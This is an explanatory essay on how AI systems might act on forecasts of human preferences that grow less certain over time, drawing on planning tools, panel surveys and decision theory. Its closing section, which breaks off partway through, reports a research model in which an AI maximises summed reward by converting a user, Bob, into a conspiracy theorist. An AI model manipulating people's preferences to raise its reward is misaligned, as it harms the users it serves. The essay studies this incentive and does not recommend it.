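# How an AI should act on forecasts of human preferences that grow vaguer with time

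## What does it mean for an AI to act on a forecast of what people will want?

Many decisions take effect years later, when the people affected may want something different from what they want now. Town planners and pension savers regularly face this problem. AI systems have begun to take part in such decisions, mostly by supplying information or advice and occasionally by acting. To do this, an AI needs some forecast of what people will want, and forecasts usually become less certain the further ahead they go.

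In a 2024 pilot, for example, the council in Lewisham, south-east London, tried an AI mapping tool that searches the borough for plots where a few homes might fit, such as a gap in a row of houses or the land behind them. The tool found an estimated 3,017 plots with room for about 9,747 homes, according to the government case study *Lewisham identifies over 3,000 small sites with housing potential*. Its accuracy ranged from 31% to 76% depending on the type of site, so planning officers still had to check the results. The borough's new Local Plan, which guides decisions on what gets built, sets out ambitions to 2040, according to Lewisham Council.

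Suppose the council approves flats on one of these plots, which is now a garden. A *preference*, as economists and most AI researchers use the word, is a ranking of outcomes. A neighbour prefers the flats to the garden if she would pick them when she could have either. A *preference forecast* is a prediction of what a person or group will want at a later date, such as what the people of 2040 will want on that plot. The *horizon* is the time between a decision and the date its outcome takes effect. If the council approves the flats in 2026 and they open in 2029, the horizon is three years for the first tenants and fourteen for whoever lives there in 2040. An *irreversible decision* is one that nobody can undo later, or can undo only with effort or expense out of proportion to the gain. Approving the flats is close to irreversible, because getting the garden back would mean paying to demolish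 a sound building. Keeping the garden is reversible, because the council can still approve flats next year.

Lewisham's tool estimates whether homes would fit, but it has no data on whether the people of 2040 will be glad of them.

### AI systems that face long horizons now

Personal agents are the most widespread AI systems that might act on forecasts of what people will want. OpenAI's Dots, which run inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, using accounts the user has given them access to. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and extended them to the $20 plan on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Most of what such an agent does has a horizon of hours or days. OpenAI's test of these abilities covers errands like booking a class or ordering groceries.

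An AI makes longer-range forecasts when it relies on its memory of a user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a 2026 overhaul of how ChatGPT stores what it learns about its users, built for "multi-year time horizons". Notes stored under the older method went stale. The new method rewrites them as time passes, so in August a trip planned for July is recorded as having happened. Preferences are harder to keep current because they have no end date. If a user once mentions being vegetarian, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to act consistently with that from then on. This is in effect a forecast that she will want next year what she wants today, with no allowance for doubt. The stored preference stands until later conversations lead the system to revise it or she corrects it herself on a summary page.

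Planning and investment tools deal with more distant dates. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that reads a user's bank and investment accounts and remembers stated goals. According to OpenAI, more than 200 million people a month already ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and future goals. One demonstration of the feature draws up a five-year plan for buying a home in Chicago. The feature cannot change anything in the accounts, so users have to act on the advice themselves. OpenAI had finance professionals help grade the answers, and the default model scored 79 out of 100. The graders could assess the advice at the time it was given, but they could not check whether the user will still want a home in Chicago in 2031. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, covers what it expects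 of firms that want to develop and deploy AI agents in financial services.

In land planning, AI so far does the preparatory work. MHCLG Digital's *The planning technology projects changing the planning system* (2026), a post from England's housing ministry, describes a platform that Plymouth uses to assess sites for its new Local Plan and a tool in Greater Cambridge that summarises residents' responses to public consultations. The Cambridge tool processed three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand. It is the closest of these systems to a preference forecaster because it works from what people say they want, but it covers only those who chose to respond and only their present views. According to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), the planning officer still weighs the competing considerations.

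### A site in an imaginary town

In an invented case that goes one step past current practice, a town asks an AI to choose between housing and open land for a site whose use begins in year *t*, counting from today. Let *D* be how much more, in millions of pounds, the residents of year *t* will value housing there than open land. If *D* is −5, open land is worth £5 million more to them than housing.

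The AI does not know *D*. Its preference forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2√*t*. The standard deviation measures how far the actual value typically falls from the mean. All these figures are invented.

The square root comes from adding up independent yearly changes. Suppose that each year something unpredictable, such as a new rail link or a fashion for gardening, moves the residents' valuation up or down with a standard deviation of 2, and that one year's change doesn't help predict the next. Each change has a variance of 4 (the square of its standard deviation), and the variances of independent changes add up. After *t* years the total variance is 4*t*, so the standard deviation is 2√*t*. The uncertainty therefore doubles when the horizon is four times as long.

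| Use begins in | Standard deviation of *D* | Range that holds *D* about two times in three | Chance that residents prefer open land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 7% |
| Year 10 | 6.3 | −3.3 to 9.3 | 32% |
| Year 30 | 11.0 | −8.0 to 14.0 | 39% |

The textbook rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A bet that wins £10 with probability 0.6 and loses £5 with probability 0.4 has an expected value of £6 − £2, or £4. For a bell curve, the expected value is the mean, so housing has an expected advantage of £3 million over open land in years 1, 10 and 30. An AI that follows the rule and must commit today picks housing in all three cases, even though the chance of disappointing the residents rises from 7% to 39%. This is the right choice on those terms, because the odds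 still favour housing. The width of the forecast starts to affect the choice when the AI has another option, such as waiting.

AI systems usually get numbers such as a mean of 3 by observing what people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the common model, which assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and assumes that people tend to choose the option with the higher expected utility but sometimes slip. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random. If two options differ by one unit of expected utility, people choose the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. The system estimates the utilities by working backwards from many observed choices.

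Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this picture leaves out much. A person may have no ranking between two things she values in different ways, such as a home for her daughter and the view from her window. And people often construct a preference from their reasons and values when a choice comes up, instead of consulting an existing ranking. If that is true of today's choices, the same problem applies to a forecast for year 30.

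### Three kinds of vagueness

People call a forecast vague for at least three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

*Spread*, measured by the standard deviation, is how widely a forecast distributes probability across the possible outcomes. It is the only kind of uncertainty in the imaginary town. The AI there is unsure what residents will want, but it is sure of the odds and can calculate with them.

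An *imprecise forecast* supports only a range of probabilities, or no probabilities at all, instead of a single distribution. Suppose two respectable population models disagree, and the AI can establish only that the mean of *D* in year 30 lies between −2 and 5, with the standard deviation still at 11. The chance that residents will prefer housing is then somewhere between 43% and 68%. Expected value doesn't settle the choice, because housing has the higher expected value at one end of the range and the lower at the other. The AI could use the midpoint, 1.5, but nothing in the evidence favours 1.5 over 0 or 4.

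In other cases there is *no fact yet* about what someone will want. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) builds on two philosophers. Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about "big decisions", which transform the person who makes them and often can't be reversed. L. A. Paul argued that some experiences change what people value in ways they cannot assess beforehand. In one of Ji's cases, a student picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also reorganising the entry-level jobs the degree leads to. A model can estimate the student's chances of employment, but not how much the student will value the resulting life, because living it will change what they value. Ji worries that a tidy probability hides this by presenting a want that is still forming as an ordinary unknown.

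A sceptic could answer that *D* will have some value in year 30, so there is something to forecast. The AI could make two forecasts, one assuming that the town builds and one assuming that it does not. For a town that is often a fair reply, but the two forecasts may well disagree. People who grew up beside a meadow may treasure it, and people who grew up on the estate that replaced it may not miss it. Each choice would then produce residents who approve of it, and the forecasts would not settle which to make. The reply also doesn't fully answer Ji's point, which concerns values that form only as people live their lives. Even a forecast for a single path has little to go on when predicting those values.

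These problems also have different remedies. Spread shrinks with time, so in year 25 the town's AI could forecast year 30 with a standard deviation of 4.5 instead of 11. Better surveys and models may turn an imprecise forecast into a precise one. If people have not yet formed the want, the AI cannot measure it, even with more data or a better model, until they have lived through part of the change.

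### Changed minds and new residents

Preferences in a place can shift because the same people come to want different things. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot tell from this request whether Alice has a craving or has changed her mind. *Drift* is lasting change in preferences, as opposed to passing fluctuation around a stable level. Cravings make it uncertain what Alice will want on a particular evening, but hardly more uncertain in ten years than next month. Drift accumulates, as the yearly pushes do in the imaginary town, so it adds more uncertainty to forecasts further ahead. Researchers have to measure how fast drift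 accumulates in real people.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the way a person evaluates things changes over time, partly because of the AI's own actions. A change in preferences that the AI causes is *influence*. For example, an assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health might make it easier for her to want the fast food.

Preferences can also shift because new people replace the old ones. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 households want housing on the site and 40 want open land. Over the years, 30 of the 60 move away, and 30 households that want open land move in. The town is now 70–30 against housing, though no household that stayed has changed its mind. The assistant can ask Alice about her first instruction, which she remembers, but nobody can ask a resident of year 30 who has not been born. The plan also affects who that resident will be, because if the town builds flats, the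 people living in them will be among those whose *D* counts.

### Four responses

An AI whose forecast becomes less certain further into the future has four main options. It can keep choices open, perhaps by leaving the site as a meadow for now. The expected gain from being able to choose later, with better knowledge, over committing now is called *option value*. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI systems favour this option more as they become less confident in their estimates of a person's preferences. The AI can also practise *deference*, leaving the decision, or a veto over it, to people. It can use *precommitment*, deliberately limiting what anyone can choose later, as a town does when it puts a legal covenant on a meadow. Or it can apply *discounting*, giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives, so that £3 million of value to the residents of year 30 counts for less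 today than the same sum in year 1.

A plan can mix these. A covenant might bind the town to protect the meadow for ten years and then let whoever lives there by then vote on whether to build housing.

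## How quickly do forecasts of people's preferences lose accuracy?

The imaginary town example assumed, for simplicity, that each year's change in preferences added to the last and none of them faded. Real preferences may behave differently. Researchers can check this because several national surveys have asked the same people the same questions for years, in some cases for decades. The results suggest that a forecast of one adult's broad attitudes loses some accuracy early and then loses little more. Forecasting a whole town's attitudes is harder because the town's population changes, as do the views of the people who stay.

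### Two ways for a forecast to widen

The town's rule is a *random walk*. Each year's preference is last year's plus an unpredictable change:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

If yearly changes are independent and each has variance σ², a forecast for year t has variance σ²t, as in the town, where σ was 2. The best forecast for any future year is today's value.

The main alternative is *mean reversion*, in which a preference that has moved away from its long-run average m tends to return:

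yₜ − m = a(yₜ₋₁ − m) + vₜ, with a between 0 and 1

When a = 0.9, a tenth of any deviation disappears each year. Old changes fade as new ones arrive, so the variance levels off at σ²/(1 − a²).

A forecaster can use this idea without knowing a. Let r be the correlation between preferences now and preferences at time t, and suppose that preferences vary around m with the same variance, s², at both dates. Take any forecast of the form m + b(y₀ − m), where y₀ is today's preference and b is the weight on today's deviation from the average. Its mean squared error is s²(1 − 2br + b²), which is smallest when b = r. The best linear forecast is therefore

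m + r(y₀ − m), with error variance s²(1 − r²)

If r is 1, today's deviation carries over in full and the forecast is exact. If r is 0, knowing today's preference doesn't help, and the forecaster is left with the average and the full variance s². Most of the accuracy goes while the correlation still looks respectable. At r = 0.9 the spread is already 44% of s, and at r = 0.6 it is 80%. (The fall in r is also one proposed reason for discounting.)

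Suppose the town's valuation of housing over open land is £3 million today but tends to return to £1 million, with a = 0.9 and the same yearly changes as before.

| Use begins in | Spread, random walk | Spread, mean reversion | Chance that residents prefer open land, random walk | Same chance, mean reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7% | 8% |
| Year 10 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 32% | 35% |
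| Year 30 | 11.0 | 4.6 | 39% | 41% |

With mean reversion, the spread has almost stopped growing by year 10. But the chance of disappointing the residents is no lower, because the forecast falls from 3 towards 1, closer to the point where they would prefer open land.

### What repeated surveys show

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, set a random walk against an extreme form of mean reversion. In their "active updating" model, a person starts from her last answer and adjusts it, and the adjustment lasts. In their "settled dispositions" model, she has a fixed baseline, and anything that pushes her off it has gone by the next interview:

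yₜ = U + vₜ

Here U is her baseline. If this model is right, a forecast for ten years ahead is as accurate as one for two years ahead.

Kiley and Vaisey used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, to test whether people actively update their views or have settled dispositions. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed three groups of people three times each, at two-year intervals. If people actively update, a person's second answer is the best predictor of her third, and her first adds nothing. If they have settled dispositions, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, and the average of the two predicts it better than either alone. For 183 questions and scales, Kiley and Vaisey estimated φ, the second answer's share of the predictive weight, which is 0.5 if people are settled and approaches 1 if they update.

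Most estimates of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes were slips or passing moods, the odd answer would be equally likely to be the first or the second, so about 129 people would repeat their new answer in the third interview. In fact 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change on this question, even though it had a higher φ than three-quarters of the others. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions. They estimated that no more than 5% of people had made a lasting change on any question.

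The same two researchers reanalyzed these data in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). They fitted both models to all three answers instead of only predicting the third, and analyzed each group of respondents separately, which turned the 183 items into 536 data sets. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of them and the active updating model in 16%, with the rest unclear. Because the questions and respondents were the same, this checks the method more than it adds new evidence.

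Four years is a short time to look for drift. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) used 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and fitted a straight-line trend for each person. He found that people keep changing in lasting ways through adulthood, but these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuate a good deal from year to year. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that the trend model fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures and puts the average lasting change in Lersch's data at about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

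These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kiley and Vaisey, like Lersch, found lasting change on most items, but the change was small. Edelmann and colleagues therefore measured how much people change, using 609 items from seven panels. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55–70% of the variation in answers, and lasting change for 3–8%. The remaining 22–37% was temporary fluctuation and measurement error. When they dropped each person's last interview, the share due to lasting change usually fell, so this change does build up over time.

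If a person's preferences follow a straight-line trend and the AI doesn't know its direction, the AI's forecast error grows in proportion to time, which is faster than in a random walk. Over ten years the effect is slight because the trends are shallow. But the lines are unsuitable for forecasts over fifty years, because a straight line is only a convenient description of the period the surveys covered.

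The averages also hide differences between topics. Edelmann and colleagues found very little lasting change in religious identification, views on gender roles and support for civil liberties. Life satisfaction, views of one's own finances and confidence in particular leaders changed much more. Answers to questions about the environment and climate changed more than answers about religion, politics or the family, which matters for a town choosing between flats and a meadow. Kiley and Vaisey noticed that change tends to last when something outside the person sustains it, such as the friends someone makes after starting to go to church, or a gun that its buyer still has two years later.

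People's judgments sometimes change because the thing they are judging has changed, even though their standards haven't. φ for confidence in the executive branch was 0.95 in the group whose interviews spanned a change of president, and 0.57 in the group interviewed entirely under Barack Obama. The town's residents might likewise come to want housing because a new rail link has opened, with no change in what they value about a place to live. An AI forecasting their preferences therefore also has to forecast whether the rail link will open.

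### Separating noise from drift in attitudes to risk

A person who gives different answers in two surveys may have changed her mind, or she may have misread the question the first time. Measurement error, such as a misreading, harms a one-year forecast as much as a twenty-year one, and better questions reduce it. Drift, meaning real change in preferences, accumulates over time, so it makes longer forecasts less accurate however good today's questionnaire is.

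The largest attempt to separate them concerns *risk preference*, a person's appetite for risk, which firms may use to match customers with investments. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures from 33 panels with 579,114 respondents. They looked at retest correlations, which compare people's scores on the same measure at two dates, over gaps of up to 20 years. Their model of the correlation after t years is equivalent to

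reliability × [(1 − change) + change × stabilityᵗ]

*Reliability* is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. *Change* is the share of those reliable differences that comes from factors that can shift, and *stability* is how much of that shifting part carries over from one year to the next. As t grows, the last term vanishes and the correlation levels off at reliability × (1 − change), which would be zero if change were 1.

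This illustration uses a reliability of 0.61, the average Bagaïni and colleagues found for people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, and invented values of 0.5 for change and 0.8 for stability. Dividing the retest correlation by the reliability corrects for measurement error and gives the correlation between the underlying preferences.

| Years between surveys | Retest correlation | Correlation of underlying preferences | Forecast spread, as a share of the spread between people |
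|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 75% |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 86% |

The last column assumes that the forecaster knows today's preference exactly. Most of the gap between the one-year retest correlation of 0.55 and a perfect 1 is noise, so the correlation alone makes attitudes to risk look less stable than they are. After 20 years the forecast is not much better than a guess based on the population average, but it has practically stopped getting worse.

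Bagaïni and colleagues found this general pattern in the real data. Retest correlations fell substantially as the gap between tests grew, but the estimates suggested some long-term stability in every category of measure. Self-ratings were most stable in middle age. Reports of how often people do risky things, such as smoking or gambling, had an average reliability of 0.60, ranging from 0.18 for ethical matters to 0.91 for smoking. Tasks in which people choose between gambles, often in a laboratory, averaged only 0.25. Their correlations fell less over time, but they started so low that they had little room to fall.

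The low figure for choice tasks is a problem for AI systems that infer preferences from people's choices. A few choices may be a poor measure of a preference, even if the preference is steady. Everyday purchases may be more informative than laboratory gambles. Pooling many observations also helps, since measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than those with one.

However, more data will not settle which risk measure to trust. The average correlation between pairs of risk measures was 0.17, and between different categories, such as self-ratings and choice tasks, it was about 0.1 or less. Poor reliability explained very little of this disagreement. A pension adviser, human or AI, could forecast a saver's questionnaire answers quite well and still know little about how she will behave when markets fall.

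### From one person to a town

The survey evidence so far is mostly about individuals and does not apply directly to groups. If 2,500 residents each change their minds independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the average varies only a fiftieth as much as one resident's view does. A forecast for the town goes wrong mainly because many residents change their minds in the same direction and because new residents replace old ones.

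Kiley and Vaisey's test isn't designed to detect the first of these. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the constant term in their equation changes and φ stays the same. So a town planner who needs to know whether the whole town might move together can't rely much on a finding that most attitudes are settled. Three interviews over four years also provide few chances to observe such a shift.

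People's preferences can change greatly over the periods that planners consider. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question.

Kiley and Vaisey could sometimes tell whether public opinion had shifted because individuals changed their minds or because younger people replaced older ones. American opinion on both gay marriage and legalising marijuana moved considerably in the years around their study. Many individuals had changed their minds about gay marriage, at a time when leading politicians were changing theirs. Kiley and Vaisey found little sign of this for marijuana, and they attribute that shift mainly to generational replacement.

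Replacement is the easier of the two to forecast, at least for a while. On several questions, including whether other people can be trusted, all the evidence of lasting change came from respondents aged 30 or under. If views on such a question settle by 30, a forecaster can survey today's 35-year-olds and have a reasonable idea of what 50-year-olds will think in fifteen years. This method becomes less useful over longer periods, because fewer of the future adults are old enough to survey today. In a town with adults spread evenly from age 18 to 77, half the adults in 30 years will be people who are now children or not yet born.

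### How well anyone forecasts the change

One obvious way to find out what people will want is to ask them. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described a systematic error in such forecasts in 2003. People expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they turn out to, which the three called *projection bias*. A simple way to write it is

predicted taste = (1 − α) × actual later taste + α × today's taste

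where α runs from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the person expects no change at all). Suppose someone rates living in the city centre at 6 out of 7 today and will rate it at 3 in ten years. With α = 0.5 she predicts 4.5. She has the direction right but sees only half of the change.

Under the earlier formulas, a forecast of no change has an error variance of 2s²(1 − r), compared with s²(1 − r²) for the best linear forecast. The two are nearly equal when r is 0.9, but when r falls below 0.5, predicting no change is less accurate than predicting the population average. ChatGPT makes this kind of forecast if it keeps a memory that a user is vegetarian until she corrects it. This does little harm for a settled habit, but a memory of a passing enthusiasm would need an expiry date.

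Outsiders often predict a person's behavior better than she does. According to research reviewed in *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), people underestimate how long their tasks will take and expect to keep resolutions that they later abandon, while observers pay more attention to how such plans usually turn out. But *Crowds Believe in You* itself finds that online prediction markets also overestimate how often people achieve their goals. These findings concern behavior, which can differ from preferences. For example, someone can fail to take up running while still wanting to.

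Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, collected data that could test projection bias directly. About every two weeks for 13 weeks, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences, on matters such as food, daily routine and taking risks, and predicted their own ratings up to 12 weeks ahead. As Li and colleagues point out, projection bias would make the predicted ratings change less than the actual ones. They have released the data, but their paper does not report this comparison.

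Li and colleagues compared preferences before and after events. At each survey, participants named a new experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again afterwards. The study counted an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By this definition, 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings changed preferences. With a threshold of one point, the share is about 70%. Neither figure measures drift, because some ratings would have moved in a fortnight without any event, and the calculation stops at two weeks, so it cannot separate a lasting change from a passing one. The sample was also unusual, since 159 of the 160 participants were under 40 and 139 worked in data annotation or AI training.

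In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) gave teams of social scientists several years of monthly data on twelve measures of the American population, including life satisfaction, racial bias and support for each main party. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the year from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams used newer data to forecast the last six months of that year. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with three mechanical rules: predict the historical average, assume a random walk, or extend a straight line. These correspond roughly to full mean reversion, no mean reversion, and a steady trend.

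In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three rules on only one of twelve measures, and overall they did no better than 802 members of the public. In the second, they beat all three on five measures, all about racial or gender bias. They did not beat all three on party support in either tournament, and that is probably the closest of the twelve measures to a preference. Teams did better if they knew the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data. The first year of the pandemic was hard to forecast, but anyone planning thirty years ahead should expect surprises of that size.

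Language models might do better, since they can draw on far more information about people than any one expert can, but the tests so far mostly concern what people think now. A survey carried out in 2021 and 2022 asked people in 125 countries how many of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, asked four models to estimate the answers for each country. The best, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by about 5 percentage points on average, roughly as good as a standard statistical model, and the worst was off by about 15. The models were less accurate for poorer and less connected countries. In the main test, the researchers also told the models how willing people in each country were to give. The study shows that a model can fill gaps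 in a survey, which would help a council that cannot afford to ask everyone, but it is not evidence that a model can predict opinion in 2040.

HorizonBench also tests whether models know a user's present preferences, but here those preferences have changed over time. Li and colleagues used language models to write six months of conversations between an assistant and each of 360 imaginary users, including life events that alter what the user wants. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never says so. Each model reads the history and picks which of five replies suits the user best. Of 25 models, the best, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. Ten did worse than chance, which is possible because Li and colleagues had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. When the models were wrong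 about a changed preference, they picked the old one 29% of the time, somewhat more than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

Changes in preferences explain only part of the low scores. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so the models struggled with long histories in general. All 25 models also predate the current generation. On a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. When the history was shortened to only the relevant conversations, adding one sentence in which the user stated her new preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. This suggests that asking someone what she wants now still works much better than inferring it from the news she shares.

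A proper test of forecasting would have a model predict the answers to surveys one, five and ten years ahead, then compare its predictions with the actual answers once the surveys are done. It would also check whether the model's stated uncertainty was accurate, since an AI that reports a wide range of likely answers may be more useful than one whose central guess is slightly better but overconfident.

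### Which forecasts stop widening

The uncertainty in a forecast of any survey answer must eventually level off. On a scale from 1 to 7, the standard deviation can't exceed 3, so no answer can follow a random walk forever. For a decision, it matters whether the uncertainty levels off within the period the decision covers.

For a person over about 30, the loss of accuracy seems to come early in forecasts of views on religion, gender roles and civil liberties. Most of the error is noise that was there from the start, so an AI should average the person's past answers instead of relying on the latest one. Forecasts of attitudes to risk lose more accuracy, but the loss also appears to level off, particularly in middle age. The error is likely to keep growing for longer when the person is young, or when the preference depends on something that is itself changing, such as her income or who is in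 government. In these cases the AI should give more weight to the most recent answer and ask again fairly often.

There is no comparable evidence that forecasts for a whole community level off. Residents' individual changes cancel out, but shared shifts and new generations still change the community's preferences, and nobody has shown that these effects can be forecast decades ahead. A value in pounds, such as the town's *D*, also lacks the ceiling of a seven-point scale. Ten years of records from one town would hardly be enough to tell whether its valuation follows a random walk or slowly returns to an average, yet by year 30 the two assumptions give spreads of 11.0 and 4.6. The chance that open land will be worth at least £8 million more than housing is 16% if the valuation follows a random walk and 2% if it returns to an average. The AI's forecast is therefore least precise about the large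 mistakes that an irreversible decision would make permanent.

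## Whose preferences should count when people change, and the AI may change them?

A forecast of what people will want in 2040 is useful only to someone who has decided to serve those future preferences. Serving them seems right for the future tenants of a block of flats. It is less clearly right for a saver who wants one thing now and will want another when she retires, and less clear still when the AI making the forecast can also affect what she comes to want. This difficulty arises even for a single adult, without considering people not yet born.

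### One person, several sets of values

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet. "This desire was not conditional on its own persistence," he wrote, meaning that he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting to be one. He did later lose the desire, and he asked whether having once had it still gave him a reason to write poems.

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide anything partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. If he was right, an AI assistant can discard a preference as soon as its user drops it. Pettigrew (2018) disagrees in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, where he compares two people. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university. Her late grandmother, who gave up her own hobbies to teach her, wanted her to go, and it seems reasonable for Roshni to let that tip the balance.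 Blandine wanted for years to be a musician. She saw less of her friends to make time to practise, and she studied hard so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago her values changed, and now she wants to study physics. Her earlier selves' work won her the university place, so Pettigrew thinks she too may give their wishes some weight when a friend asks her to join a band.

One objection is that the grandmother died still valuing education, whereas Blandine gave up her old values. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's earlier selves also kept its values for as long as it existed. This answer works only if a person is a series of selves, and Brandt need not accept that. But Pettigrew needs only some cases in which a past preference may count, and the most plausible are those where the earlier self made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

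His general proposal treats a person as a kind of company. Her past, present and future selves are its members, and the present self is its chief executive. She should choose the option with the highest value of

Σ (probability of state *s*) × Σ (weight of self *i*) × (utility to self *i* in state *s*)

where the weights add up to 1. The probabilities are those of the present self. Each "state" specifies how the world turns out and also what the person will value at each time, so the preference forecast enters the formula through the probabilities.

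One of Pettigrew's examples shows that forecasting a person's later preferences is separate from deciding how much weight to give them. Aneri has offers from the police and from a conservation team. The police job leaves little room for self-direction, which would frustrate her as she is now, but police work tends to make people value conformity more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would score conservation 7 both now and later, and the police job 3 now but 8 once it had changed her values. If *w* is the weight on her present self, the police job is worth 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*), which exceeds 7 only when *w* is below 0.2. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the job leaves her values unchanged, so that she still scores it 3. Her later self's expected score for the police job falls to 6.5, and conservation is the better choice for any *w*. A better forecast can therefore settle some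 cases, but when it doesn't, someone has to choose *w*.

Pettigrew doesn't think rationality determines how much weight each of a person's selves should get. He suggests giving more weight to selves who share many of the present self's memories, beliefs and values, an idea he takes from Parfit. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory then gives little practical guidance. She discusses Fernando, whose pension scheme lets him irrevocably commit 10% of his payments to charity. He wants to do so, but knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to selves like his present one favours the charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer the charity later. By the same reasoning, she should lock in the portraits, which seems wrong.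 Pettigrew could add that morally better values deserve more weight, but then the theory can justify almost any answer. For an AI built on these lines, Burri's objection means that a designer, a user or a regulator has to choose the weights, because more data about users will not supply them.

L. A. Paul objects to the forecast itself. She thinks people cannot assess transformative experiences beforehand. These experiences are *epistemically* transformative, because a person learns what they are like only by having them, and *personally* transformative, because they change what she values. Becoming a parent may be one. Pettigrew replies that a person who doesn't know how much she will value parenthood can assign probabilities to the possibilities, and that other people's experience can inform those probabilities. Paul answers that someone who decides from statistics about strangers is no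 longer making the choice her own. The philosopher Sarah Moss adds that such statistics don't amount to knowledge about oneself. Pettigrew accepts Moss's point when the statistics are sparse, but he thinks a decision needs only justified probabilities, which good evidence can provide without giving knowledge.

That reply seems sufficient for a forecaster, since weather forecasters don't know whether it will rain next week either. It is less convincing for an adviser. An AI with data on thousands of parents could tell a couple that 80% of people like them are glad they had children. Paul would then worry that the couple might treat the figure as the answer to a question about what kind of people they want to become.

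### When the AI can change the person

Pettigrew's chooser has no incentive to make herself easy to please, but an AI that earns reward when people are satisfied might have an incentive to change them in that way. Carroll and colleagues built their model to study this incentive.

They start from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step choice in AI. At each step the AI observes the state of the world and takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the step. In their *dynamic-reward* version, the person also has a "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. Because the AI's action can change both the world and the person, the reward function she had before a step may score it differently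 from the one she has afterward.

A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Learning more about the person doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it exists even when the AI already knows all of her possible reward functions and how each action would change her, as Carroll and colleagues assume. The hard part is deciding how to score a whole course of events. They prove that once someone specifies this, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again.

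In the main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to his old self if the system stops. The original Bob scores each showing at −100 and each step of doing nothing at 10. The converted Bob scores a showing at +100 and doing nothing at −100. The original Bob would not want to be shown the theories even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and the converted Bob would want to be shown them even if he stopped being one.

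Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. His first exposure lowers the total by 100, because the original Bob scores it. After that, the converted Bob does the scoring.

| Steps the system plans for | Total for doing nothing | Total for showing conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps on, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. The converted Bob really is satisfied, so the system can do this without ever misreading him.

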